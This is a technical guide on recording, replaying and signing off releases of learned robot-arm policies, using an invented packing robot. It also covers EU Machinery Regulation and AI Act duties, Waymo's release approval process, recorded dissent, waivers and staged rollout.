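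Stopping isn't always safe either. If the arm has pinned a finger against the edge of the tote when it stops, its brakes may hold the finger there. The dummy-hand test should therefore include a trapped hand, and staff on each shift should practise freeing one.

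## Keep failure recordings that others can replay

The candidate dropped four items in dim light with a full tote. The results table gives the number of drops but not the cause. The gripper may have closed on the corner of a box, or it may have held the item well and opened too early. Finding out requires the failure recording, which contains the synchronised sensor data, robot state, actions and software versions from the failed trial. The developer uses the recording to repair the policy, the testers use it to check the next release, and an investigator may need it years later.

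### Three kinds of replay

Engineers use the word "replay" for three procedures that support very different conclusions.

| Kind of replay | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the synchronised recording | What happened, and in what order | What another policy would have done |
| Feeding the recorded observations to a policy | What the policy outputs for those inputs | Whether the robot would have succeeded |
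| Rebuilding the scene, in simulation or on the robot | How often a policy succeeds from a very similar start | That the rebuilt scene matches the original in every way that matters |

Watching the recording settles many questions about what happened. If the video shows a jar falling as the gripper opens, the action log shows whether the policy commanded the gripper to open. Comparing the two works only if the camera and the arm share a clock. A clock error of 100 milliseconds could make the fall appear to come before the command that caused it.

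In the second kind of replay, the testers feed the recorded images and robot states to a policy and look at the movements it outputs, without moving a robot. They should start with the checkpoint that failed. Given the same inputs and random seeds, it should output nearly the same movements as in the log. If it doesn't, either the recording lacks something the policy depended on or the software has changed.

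Developers often want to see how a new version of the policy responds to an old recording, but the result can mislead them. A recording is a sequence of alternating observations and actions: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. The second observation depends on the first action. If the new version responds to o₁ with a different action, the robot would see something other than o₂, but the recording can supply only o₂.

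Suppose the old version gripped a jar by its lid, and the new version would grip it 20 mm lower. The recorded images still show a gripper on the lid, so from then on the new version is responding to a situation it would have avoided. Its outputs can't show whether the lower grip would have held, so this kind of replay can't show that the developer has fixed the failure. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), which models robots working with people, adds a second reason: a person would also have reacted differently if the robot had moved differently.

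Scores on recorded data can rank policies in the wrong order. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy to put a ball in a basket. He measured how far their outputs differed from a person's actions in 25 recorded demonstrations, then compared these errors with the results of 930 real trials. The kind of policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its resting position, a failure that can't appear in demonstrations because the person always moved.

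Part of this reversal may come from scoring the policies over different lengths of movement. But two policies scored over the same length, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost equal errors and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. The results come from one task on one cheap arm. They also concern recorded demonstrations, whereas failure recordings contain the situations in which a policy failed. If the arm never started moving, for example, the scene stays the same until the policy moves the arm, so testers can use the recording to see whether a new version would start, but not what would happen next.

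The third kind of replay is the only one in which the new version's movements affect what happens next. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which errors on recorded actions predicted real success poorly, with an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.92 for simulations that closely matched the real scenes. Simulation has its own errors, so a serious failure needs to be replayed on the real robot in a rebuilt scene.

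### What to log

| Entry | Question that needs it |
|---|---|
| All camera streams, including one from outside the arm | Did the elbow touch the lamp, out of the wrist camera's view? |
| Robot state | Where was the gripper when the jar slipped? |
| Commanded and executed actions | Did the policy choose the wrong movement, or did the controller alter it? |
| Forces | Did the fingers squeeze the jar or barely touch it? |
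| Timestamps from one clock | Which event came first? |
| Instruction | What did the robot receive as its task? |
| Random seeds | Can the policy generate the same movement again? |
| Software and calibration versions | Is the system under investigation the one that failed? |
| Operator interventions | Who stopped the arm, when and why? |
| Reset image | How did the scene look at the start? |

*UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides a procedure that a company could adapt. The benchmark has ten tabletop tasks, with 50 real trials per task for each policy. For every trial, the operator works from a reset image and a file that lists each object and its position on a marked grid. The middle column below summarises the benchmark's checklist, and the last column adds proposals for the invented packing robot.

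| Stage | UMI-Bench's checks | Additions for the packing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | Table, objects, lighting, wrist camera, calibration, checkpoint, software version, logging folder and scoring script | Light reading on the tote floor, checkpoint hash |
| Scene reset | The scene matches the reset image and the scene file | A photo of each layer in the tote |
| During the trial | The right checkpoint is running, and the system is logging video, robot state, action chunks, timestamps and runtime messages | Forces, random seeds and interventions |
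| After the trial | The package contains the metadata, scene file, video, all logs and the score | The same checkpoint reproduces the logged actions from the recorded inputs |
| Scoring audit | The score follows from the recorded final state and matches the rubric and any failure notes | A second person watches the whole trial |

The last addition matters because UMI-Bench scores a trial by its final state, which can hide the unsafe successes described earlier.

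The company also has to save the images exactly as the policy received them. UMI-Bench's cameras produce 1,280-by-1,280-pixel images, but its software shrinks them to 224 by 224 for the policy. Ordinary video compression alters the pixels slightly, which may be enough to change the policy's output. Storing the full-size stream uncompressed, at 100 frames a second, would take almost 15 GB per camera for a 30-second trial. If the policy uses ten small images a second, storing those uncompressed takes about 45 MB. The company can keep the exact small images and a compressed full-size video for people to watch.

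### File formats

Many robots run the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), software that passes messages between a robot's programs. Its recording tool, rosbag2, saves these messages to a file, often in the MCAP format. MCAP is a good choice for the original recording because one file can hold messages from every sensor, each with its own timestamp, along with descriptions of how to read them.

The LeRobot format, from Hugging Face's robot-learning library, is more convenient for training. It stores robot states and actions in tables and usually stores camera images as compressed video, all at one frame rate. Converting a log to this format can discard evidence. For example, UMI-Bench's tools can reduce a recording from 60 frames a second to 20, which could hide the moment when a jar starts to slip. The company should keep the original log and treat the LeRobot version as a copy.

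### Why an exact repeat may be impossible

Even with a complete log, a second run can differ from the first for three main reasons.

The first is rounding on graphics processors (GPUs). In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding the sum drops the 1. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change with the hardware, the software version or sometimes from run to run. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can grow as the robot moves.

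Timing is the second reason. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues explain in *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) that a ROS 2 application can behave differently across runs and computers even with the same inputs. When several messages arrive at almost the same time, ROS 2 starts with whichever is ready first, according to *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026). A camera image that arrives a millisecond late may miss one decision and affect the next.

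Engineers can control much of this variation. Huang and colleagues make every program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed moments. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) got identical results from ROS 2 simulations on different processors, usually without changing the original code. The idea is also older than learned policies. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003) reproduced software runs on a full-scale industrial robot controller and found the extra computing load acceptable.

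Contact is the third reason, and software can't remove it from the real world. A fraction of a millimetre may decide whether a finger catches the rim of a jar or slides off. Simulated contact can be unreliable too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) lists 13 replays of one simulated task, each with its original random seed. Six recorded failures became successes, and three successes became failures. The list doesn't show how common such changes are, but it is a good reason to repeat any simulated replay several times.

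### Linking a recording to a release

A recording is much less useful if nobody can tell which policy it came from or whether a later policy trained on it. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that tracks both. It uses language models to review recorded runs and prepare the records, and people check uncertain cases and approve important decisions.

| Record in RoboLineage | Contents |
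|---|---|
| Raw recording | The rosbag2 files and their hashes |
| Review | Whether the run succeeded, where it failed and which images support this |
| Dataset decision | Whether the run goes to training, human review, a failure pool or rejection |
| Dataset lock | A frozen list of the training recordings and their hashes, completed before training |
| Policy record | Checkpoint hash, parent policy, dataset lock and code version |
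| Evaluation summary | Trial results, safety problems and regressions |
| Deployment ticket | A recommendation to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, with checks and approvals |

Each record points to the ones it depends on, so an investigator can start from the ticket, find the policy and its dataset lock, and list every recording the policy learned from. To correct a record, someone adds a new one and leaves the old one in place. The ticket is only advice, so a person still has to approve the release and switch the robot to the new policy.

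In a sample case from the software's release package, the gripper misses an object because it is off-centre. The review marks the run as a failed grasp, and the dataset decision is to exclude it from training but save it in the failure pool. A later summary shows too few demonstrations from that part of the table, and the software recommends collecting more there.

The researchers tested the review stage on 500 recorded runs of 25 tasks on three kinds of robot. Two experts labelled each run independently, then agreed on a final label.

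| Reviewer | Correct outcome | Correct failure phase | Expert-rejected runs admitted to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model given only video frames or a video summary | 78.4% | 58.0% | 16.0% |
| RoboLineage, using the same model | 96.0% | 88.0% | 2.1% |
| Agreement between the two experts | 97.0% | 91.0% | Not applicable |

The results are much better than those from simply showing the video to a model, and they come close to the rate at which the experts agree with each other. The 2.1% is 4 of 194 rejected runs, so the true rate could be from about 0.8% to 5.2%. In one of these errors, a stack of cubes looked stable in the last image but slid out of place afterwards. Recordings should therefore continue for several seconds after the robot finishes.

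The software also cut the time operators spent reviewing 30 runs from 59 minutes to 9. But its developers ran the test themselves, so an independent trial would be useful. They evaluated the links, dataset locks and tickets only as part of the whole system, so the accuracy figures don't show how much these records help someone trace a release. The 2.1% also refers to bad training data, not unsafe releases. The company could use software like this to sort recordings, but it gets 4% of outcomes wrong, so people should still score the sign-off trials.

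### Naming failure types

A list of failure types lets the company compare releases. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) replayed logs and videos from several cameras and gave each failed trial one main label for the first error that led to the failure. If an arm misses an item, picks it up on the second attempt and then drops it, the label is "drop", because the robot recovered from the miss.

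Of their 180 failures, 32% were errors in approaching or gripping the object, 18% were errors in releasing or placing it, and 9% were "perception misalignment". An observer can see a missed grip, but perception misalignment is a suspected cause, so one trial could fit both labels. A sign-off record should have separate fields for the visible failure and its suspected cause.

| Label (invented example) | Rule |
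|---|---|
| Never started | The arm doesn't leave its starting position |
| Empty grip | The gripper closes and rises without an item |
| Drop | An item that the gripper has lifted falls before it reaches the tray |
| Misplacement | The gripper releases the item, but it isn't wholly inside the tray |
| Damage | The tray camera shows a tear in the packaging |
| Timeout | The 30 seconds run out without any of the other errors |

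Another field should record how the robot responded to its error. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a simulated robot that failed to pick up a bowl and carried its empty gripper to the plate anyway. A packing robot that did this might count an empty slot as filled. If a robot takes varied instructions, the list also needs planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object or skipping a step. *Guardian* (2025) separates these from errors in carrying out a step.

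Outcome labels need checking against the recordings. Cowling reports an audit that corrected 27 of 1,340 labels. The record should also state whether it counts trials or attempts within trials. *Failing Forward* (2026), for example, first describes 424 attempts from 150 failed trials, then lists the same 424 as failed trials in a table.

### Choosing recordings without cherry-picking

The invented company keeps recordings of all 400 trials, including the successes, which can contain dangerous movements that nobody noticed at the time. A developer who chose which recordings to keep could leave out the most embarrassing failures.

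The person who approves the release can't watch every recording, so a fixed rule should choose which ones she sees. In this example, she sees every safety violation, every drop and the eight layouts where only the baseline succeeded in dim light with a full tote. She watches the recordings of both versions for those eight layouts, which takes at most eight minutes. Software also picks a random sample of the remaining trials, and the record includes the random seed so that others can repeat the draw.

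The selection should include at least one recording of every failure type, because a random sample alone can miss a serious type. If such a type makes up 5% of all failures, 20 randomly chosen failure recordings will miss it about 36% of the time.

### Turning a failure into a test

Testers can turn the recordings of the four drops into tests for the next release. They rebuild each layout from the reset image and the photos of each layer, and match the original lighting. They then run the failed version and the new version ten times each, in random order.

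The failed version is worth running again because the company chose layouts on which it had failed, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. Suppose it would fail only half the time on the 11 layouts it failed in dim light with a full tote. If the testers ran an unchanged copy once on each, it would solve five or six, and the company might wrongly conclude that the developer had fixed it.

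If the failed version drops the item in nine of ten repeats and the new version in none, the improvement is clear. If the failed version drops it in only three and the new version in none, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21, so the testers need more repeats before they can claim a fix. Ten repeats of each version on all 11 layouts would take 220 trials, so the company repeats only the four layouts with drops, which takes 80 trials, and tests the seven with empty grips in simulation.

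A simulated copy is a useful test only if the version that failed also fails in it. If that version succeeds every time, the simulation probably lacks whatever caused the failure, and the new version's success there means little. The testers can also move the items a few millimetres to check that the repair works beyond one exact layout. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a similar method for creating missed grips in simulation. The researchers restore a recorded scene, replay the arm's movements with a small offset and save a file that links each variant to its source. The packing company also needs to record which original failure each test came from.

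These tests stay in use for later releases because further training could bring the failure back. Their results belong in a separate table and don't count towards the 44 successes that a condition needs, because the developer has already seen these layouts.

### Storage, privacy and tamper evidence

Storing every recording is cheap for the trials but not for daily use. RoboLineage's raw recordings averaged about 76 MB each. At that size, the company's 400 trials would take about 30 GB, while 1,000 picks a day would take about 28 TB a year. In daily use, the site can instead keep a short rolling recording and save it permanently when a pick fails, someone intervenes or a sensor registers a collision. It should also save a small random sample of ordinary picks, because an unnoticed failure won't trigger any of these rules. The weights and software need to stay available for as long as the recordings,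 or nobody will be able to run the failed version again.

The cameras will also record packers' hands, and perhaps their faces and conversations. Yang and colleagues say data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires, applies to robot logs much as it does to other AI systems. The invented site points its cameras at the bench, records no sound, tells the packers what it keeps and forbids managers to use the videos to judge the packers' work. Each recording has a deletion date, subject to any retention period the law requires.

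Blurring faces protects people, but it changes the images, so a policy may respond differently to the blurred version. Blurring a hand may also destroy the most important evidence of an accident. The company can keep the original under restricted access, log everyone who opens it and share a blurred copy. RoboLineage's release package instead contains labels, selected images and hashes, so outsiders can recalculate the results without the private full-resolution videos.

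Hashes can reveal changes to the recordings, as they do for the weights. The company calculates a hash for each recording, lists the hashes in one file and prints that file's hash in the signed record. Someone who controls all the files could change a recording and recalculate every hash, so the site or an outside archive should hold its own copy of the signed record.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the company calculated the hash, but not that the recording was complete or that nobody deleted a failed trial beforehand. The invented company therefore numbers all 400 trials before testing starts. Every number needs a recording or a signed explanation of why there isn't one.

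## Check the record against law and safety standards

The invented company chooses to record all 400 trials, but European law will require it to keep other documents. Most of these requirements come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

The main duties fall on the manufacturer, including a company that builds a machine for its own use. An arm sold without a specific application is "partly completed machinery" and needs a shorter file. A warehouse that buys such an arm and adds a gripper, a policy and a scanner has therefore probably become the manufacturer of a packing machine.

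### Technical documentation, risk assessment and instructions

Before the machine enters service, its manufacturer has to compile technical documentation. It describes the machine and its intended use, the risk assessment, the protective measures, the residual risks (those that remain after all safeguards are in place), and the results of tests that verify compliance. If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the manufacturer also has to describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how it was developed, tested and validated.

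That last item is close to a sign-off record, but it covers only safety-related operations. A missed grip that delays the packer by a few seconds doesn't have to appear anywhere. A drop might have to, because the regulation requires manufacturers to give particular attention to preventing objects held by a machine from falling. The candidate's four drops belong in the risk assessment if a falling jar could injure someone.

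In the risk assessment, the manufacturer defines the machine's limits, identifies hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each injury is, and decides which risks to reduce. It must first remove hazards through design, then add guards or other protective devices, and use written warnings only for the risks that remain, not in place of a guard it could have fitted.

The assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the instructions don't intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a packer might reach over the scanner's plane to free a jar. Forbidding this in the manual isn't enough, because protective devices must not be easy to bypass.

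Users must receive instructions that describe the intended use, the residual risks, and the ways experience has shown people might misuse the machine. Where the do-not-deploy list concerns someone's safety, much of it must therefore reach the site in these instructions. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires a manufacturer's instructions to give the uncertainty of any noise measurement, but it does not require them to give the uncertainty of a robot arm's success rate.

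### When a learned policy is a safety function

The strictest rules apply to machine learning that performs a safety function. The Machinery Regulation defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. The EU AI Act uses a related term, "safety component", which legislators narrowed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system doesn't qualify just because it provides automation or is part of a regulated machine.

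The same law also treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its stated purpose, so describing such a system as mere automation does not seem to let a developer avoid the rules. The developer of a robot that works beside people also has to show what protects them. If the developer relies on the policy having learned to avoid hands, then the policy is the protective measure.

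| Invented case | Safety function? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy packs items, and a separate scanner stops the arm | Probably not | The scanner protects people even if the policy fails |
| A learned model stops the arm when it sees a hand | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent an injury |
| A failure detector calls the packer after an empty grip | No | It saves time |
| The policy works beside people with no separate safeguard | Almost certainly | People depend on it to avoid them |

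The first answer depends on whether the scanner detects every foreseeable approach, including a hand from above, and on what harm a failed pick can cause. A glass shard in a customer's tray could endanger health even if nobody was near the arm, so the company should get legal advice on that case.

The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of them cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. If the packing machine's policy isn't a safety function, the machine is in none of the six categories and its manufacturer can assess it internally.

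The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, which would leave out a hand detector with fixed weights. On a broader reading, it covers any safety function whose behaviour comes from training. A company that plans to use a learned hand detector should ask a notified body before building it.

Third-party assessment could also slow retraining. One route is a type examination, in which the notified body examines the design and a sample machine and issues a certificate for up to five years. The manufacturer must report any change that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. A developer who retrains a hand detector every month could therefore need a new approval every month. This is a strong practical reason to keep safety functions out of the policy.

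For other policies, retraining rarely has this effect. The regulation applies the manufacturer's duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification". A change, including a software update, counts as one only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A new checkpoint usually won't meet all these conditions, though it is always a new release in the sign-off record.

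### What to log and how long to keep it

A machine must be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to record any change to its software or configuration. The hash in the sign-off record could help meet this requirement.

| Record | Minimum period | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | 10 years after the machine is sold or enters service | Machinery Regulation |
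| Log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | 5 years after the upload | Machinery Regulation |
| Data on safety decisions made by software in self-evolving, autonomous machines | 1 year after collection | Machinery Regulation |
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | 6 months | AI Act |
| Technical documentation of high-risk AI systems | 10 years | AI Act |

"Intervention" in the second row probably means someone accessing or changing the software, not a packer freeing a stuck jar. The Machinery Regulation also limits the purpose of the logs in the second and third rows to proving compliance when an authority asks. The company wants to use its failure recordings for repairs and training, so it should store them separately from those logs.

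None of these periods covers a video of an ordinary failed pick. If the company deletes its recordings after a year, it may comply with the law but be unable to explain a later accident.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act requires much more detailed documentation for systems it classifies as high-risk. The documentation must identify the system's version, describe the training data and test methods, and include test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. The system must also log events automatically while it runs. Of the rules discussed here, these requirements are the closest to a sign-off record.

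An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it meets two tests. It must be a safety component or the product itself, and product law must require a third-party assessment. The packing policy probably fails the second test, even if a lawyer decides that the glass shard makes it a safety component.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. They postpone the high-risk rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. They also postpone the rules for uses listed separately in the Act, such as monitoring workers' performance, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A warehouse that used the robot's cameras to rate its packers could come under the rules for listed uses, whether or not the robot's policy is itself classed as high-risk.

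The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products that most of the AI Act doesn't apply to directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers won't, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the Act. Medical devices were not moved, so a learned policy in a surgical robot could still have to meet the Act's own requirements.

For machines, the requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission has to add rules for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's requirements on documentation, logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The Commission still has to settle the exact wording, but a company that builds a learned hand detector today should expect to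 need signed test reports for it.

### What the robot standards leave open

Laws of this kind set goals, and engineers use standards to meet them. In the EU, a machine that follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Before the Omnibus passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist.

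ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and covers functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and reach. Part 2 is for integrators, who turn an arm into a working cell. Integrators have to assess the risks of the whole application, including the gripper and the items it carries, choose safeguards, check that they work, and give the user the information needed to operate the cell safely. Part 2 now also includes limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch people.

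An integrator can fit a learned policy into this scheme by making sure the safeguards work whatever movement the policy outputs. But the standard doesn't set a success rate or number of trials for the policy, or give a method for choosing test conditions. The integrator also has to decide how much validation to repeat after retraining.

Using the policy itself as the safeguard would be much harder. Engineers often design robot safety functions to performance level d, a reliability grade in ISO 13849-1 that allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The company would have to run the robot for about 3 million hours, or more than 340 years, without a failure to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. Engineers normally reach such a grade through circuit design, known failure rates of the parts and built-in fault checks, but there is no comparable method yet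 for a large neural network.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to help with this problem by setting out requirements, guidance and examples for AI in safety functions. It was still in draft in 2025, so a company should check which parts are now available. Even when complete, the series won't by itself create a presumption of conformity in the EU, because it is a technical specification.

Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safer, but a humanoid has to balance and may fall on someone if it loses power. The Machinery Regulation already requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks", but manufacturers have no dedicated standard for how a balancing robot should do this. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, and plans to publish it in 2028. Until then, a sign-off record for a humanoid needs its own tests of what happens when the robot stops, loses power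 or falls.

### United States

US law requires less documentation before a robot starts work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. Employers must follow its general rules on machine guarding and cutting off power during maintenance, and keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The US version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry knew about a hazard.

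No federal agency approves industrial robots before sale. An injured worker can sue the manufacturer under state law over a defective design or a missing warning, and either side could use the sign-off record as evidence. For household robots, companies also have to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission any defects that could create a substantial hazard.

### Which parts of the record the law requires

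None of these rules requires a comparison with the baseline or a confidence interval for a success rate, but leaving them out could still be a legal risk. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to consider the current state of science and technology to avoid liability, and a court might ask why a company ignored a test that researchers in its field routinely use.

The table applies to the invented packing machine in the EU from 20 January 2027, assuming its policy isn't a safety function. All the rules in the table come from the Machinery Regulation.

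| Part of the record | Closest legal requirement | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact release | Identify the software needed for safe operation and record changes | Partly; training data and parent policy aren't covered |
| Conditions of use | State the intended use and the limits of the machine | Yes |
| Simulation results | Keep results of tests that verify compliance | Only if they support a safety claim |
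| Real trials per condition | Keep results of tests that verify compliance | Only for safety, with no set number of trials |
| Confidence intervals | None for success rates | **No** |
| Comparison with the baseline | None | **No** |
| Untested conditions | Assess foreseeable hazards and misuse | Partly; no list of missing tests |
| Do-not-deploy list | Reduce risks, then warn about misuse and residual risks | Partly; only for safety |
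| Failure recordings | None for ordinary failed picks | **No** |
| Decision | Sign a declaration that the machine complies | Partly; no reasons for releasing this version |

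## Decide, sign and state what reopens the decision

The legal declaration doesn't cover why the company chose this version of the policy over the one it already had, so the sign-off record needs a separate decision page. That page names the person who decided and lists the limits she set, the objections she heard and the events that would reopen the decision.

The most detailed published account of such a decision is *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). It describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, approves each new release of its driving system.

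### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's reviewers judge a release on twelve criteria, which the table sorts into four groups.

| Group | Waymo's criteria | Counterpart for the packing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation | Hazard analysis, locked settings and a passing test for each requirement |
| Driving performance | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists | Success, collisions and interventions in each condition |
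| Severe outcomes | Scenarios with high injury potential, worst plausible severity of each software bug | The entry for a hand in the cell |
| Open problems | Risk management, monitoring in the field | Untested conditions, do-not-deploy list, stop triggers |

Some of these criteria measure the car's driving. To test collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares its system with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. To predict collision risk, it estimates collisions per million miles at each severity level and compares them with a human rate. "Impeded progress" covers cars that stop or get stranded where they hold up others, much as a robot arm might freeze over a tote. Other criteria measure whether the engineers have finished their work, such as the share of planned safety analyses completed.

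Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together without a formula, and no criterion automatically outranks the rest. A single event can block a release or restrict cars already on the road, and Favarò and colleagues report that both have happened. Ando prefers firmer gates and also applies them to cybersecurity and the traceability of updates.

Deciding without fixed pass rules makes sense for twelve very different kinds of evidence, but it also makes a bad result easier to explain away when a launch date is close. A company with four test conditions and one approver is probably better off with fixed pass rules. The approver can then use her judgment to refuse a release that passed, but not to approve a condition that failed.

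Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before every evaluation. Three tiers of staff take part:

- **Methodology owners.** Each testing method has a specialist in charge, who proposes targets and writes a report on every release.
- **Steering committee.** Senior technical and managerial staff review these proposals and reports, then draft a recommendation.
- **Safety Board.** The board approves the targets beforehand and makes the release decision afterwards.

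The board therefore commits to a target before it knows whether the release will meet it. The paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. Favarò and colleagues warn that the twelve criteria aren't enough without the company's other safety processes.

In the invented company, the test lead does the work of a methodology owner. The site safety engineer and the shift manager review his report, and one approver makes the decision.

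At Waymo, the board that approves a release also decides which driving conditions to include, how fast to roll it out, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. It could, for example, leave out dense fog for now. The limit on miles matters because total harm depends on miles driven as well as risk per mile. While that risk is uncertain, a small fleet limits the damage if the estimate is too low.

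### What does not carry over to robot arms

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police and insurers record crashes, and because crashes can be counted per mile for both. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of how many jars human packers break or lamps they hit per thousand picks. The invented site can measure its own packers' errors, but injuries at one bench are too rare to give a useful rate.

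The site also has much less field data than Waymo, which combines tests of the new release with driving data from earlier releases that still behave similarly. The packing robot makes 1,000 picks a day, or 250,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the baseline had no collisions in that year, its true rate would probably be below about 1.2 per 100,000 picks, but that figure wouldn't apply to the retrained candidate.

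Waymo runs its own taxi service and can suspend it, whereas a robot developer usually hands the arm to a customer's warehouse. This is the hardest difference to deal with, because the customer may replace the lamps, buy deeper totes or move the bench next to a window without telling the developer. The contract should therefore list the changes that the customer has to report.

The limit on exposure does carry over, with picks per day in place of miles.

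### The possible decisions

A sign-off record needs a "deploy with limits" option, which RoboLineage's release ticket lacks, because a candidate policy will often be ready for only part of the work.

| Decision | When it fits | What the record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Every condition passed and no release blocker is open | The rollout plan |
| Deploy with limits | Some conditions passed, and the site can keep the robot out of the rest | Who or what does the excluded work |
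| Hold | A release blocker is open | Who has to resolve it, and by when |
| Collect more data | The trials are too few to pass or fail the candidate | The number of new trials, fixed beforehand |
| Roll back | The version in use proves worse or more dangerous than its trials suggested | Which earlier release takes over, with its own do-not-deploy list |

For the invented site, the approver can estimate how many picks would fail each day under each option. She multiplies each version's failure rate in the latest trials by the 400, 300, 100 and 200 picks a day expected in the four conditions.

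| Option (invented data) | Expected failed picks per day |
|---|---|
| Baseline everywhere | 104 |
| Candidate everywhere | 70 |
| Candidate in standard light, baseline in dim light | 48 |
| Candidate in three conditions, baseline in dim light with a full tote | 42 |

If she had only the first two rows, she might release the candidate everywhere and accept 44 failures a day in a single condition. The fourth option is the best and is consistent with the pass rule. But the site has no sensor for tote fill yet, so she starts with the third option and switches to the fourth when the site installs one.

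Even with foil still excluded, the release would roughly halve the number of failed picks.

Rolling back needs its own test because old weights may no longer work if the site has since changed the gripper or a camera. Ando lists rollback success among the evidence a developer should report. Here the baseline stays on the arm to handle dim light, so the site will find out quickly if the baseline stops working.

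### Recorded dissent and time-limited waivers

Four signatures under a decision can hide a serious disagreement. I propose that the record include each objector's name and reason, the evidence that would settle the question, and the approver's answer.

In the invented example, the test lead objects to using the baseline in dim light with a full tote and would rather have a packer do these picks. The baseline succeeded in 46 of 50 trials under those conditions in the latest round, but in only 43 of 50 in the first round, one short of the pass mark. The approver answers that the baseline passed in the round planned for this decision, but she orders a test on another 50 layouts within a month. If the baseline fails that test, a packer takes over these picks.

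Company lawyers may not want objections written down, because an injured worker could use them in court. But without a written record, the company would find it hard to show that anyone had considered the problem.

A waiver is written permission to go ahead with a release that misses one of the company's own requirements. In a related practice, Waymo declares a risk an "escalated issue" if it remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it. An escalated issue needs review, approval and a target date for resolving it.

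In the invented trials, a loose cable left 12 of the 400 recordings without force data. The company's rules require complete recordings, so the approver signs a 30-day waiver, and the testers repeat those 12 layouts before it expires. The waiver's expiry date goes into the file that the controller reads before it starts. If nobody has closed the waiver by that date, the controller runs only the baseline. Without this check, people tend to renew waivers out of habit.

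The company doesn't allow waivers for anything that protects people. It allows a second waiver for the same requirement only if someone brings new evidence.

### Start with few picks and say what stops the robot

The approver can't sign while a hand in the cell is still listed as a release blocker, so the site safety engineer runs the dummy-hand test. The arm stops before contact in all 30 planned combinations of hand position and timing. Thirty successes alone are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, so the approver also relies on the scanner's safety rating.

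The evidence on collisions is weaker. The candidate had none in 200 trials, but only 100 of those took place in standard light, where it will start work. Zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so the company raises the number of picks only as the evidence improves.

| Stage (invented) | Candidate's picks per day | Length | Highest plausible collision rate at the start | Collisions per day at that rate |
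|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 days | 3% | 3 |
| 2 | 300 | 10 days | 0.3% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 700 | Until the approval expires | 0.07% | 0.5 |

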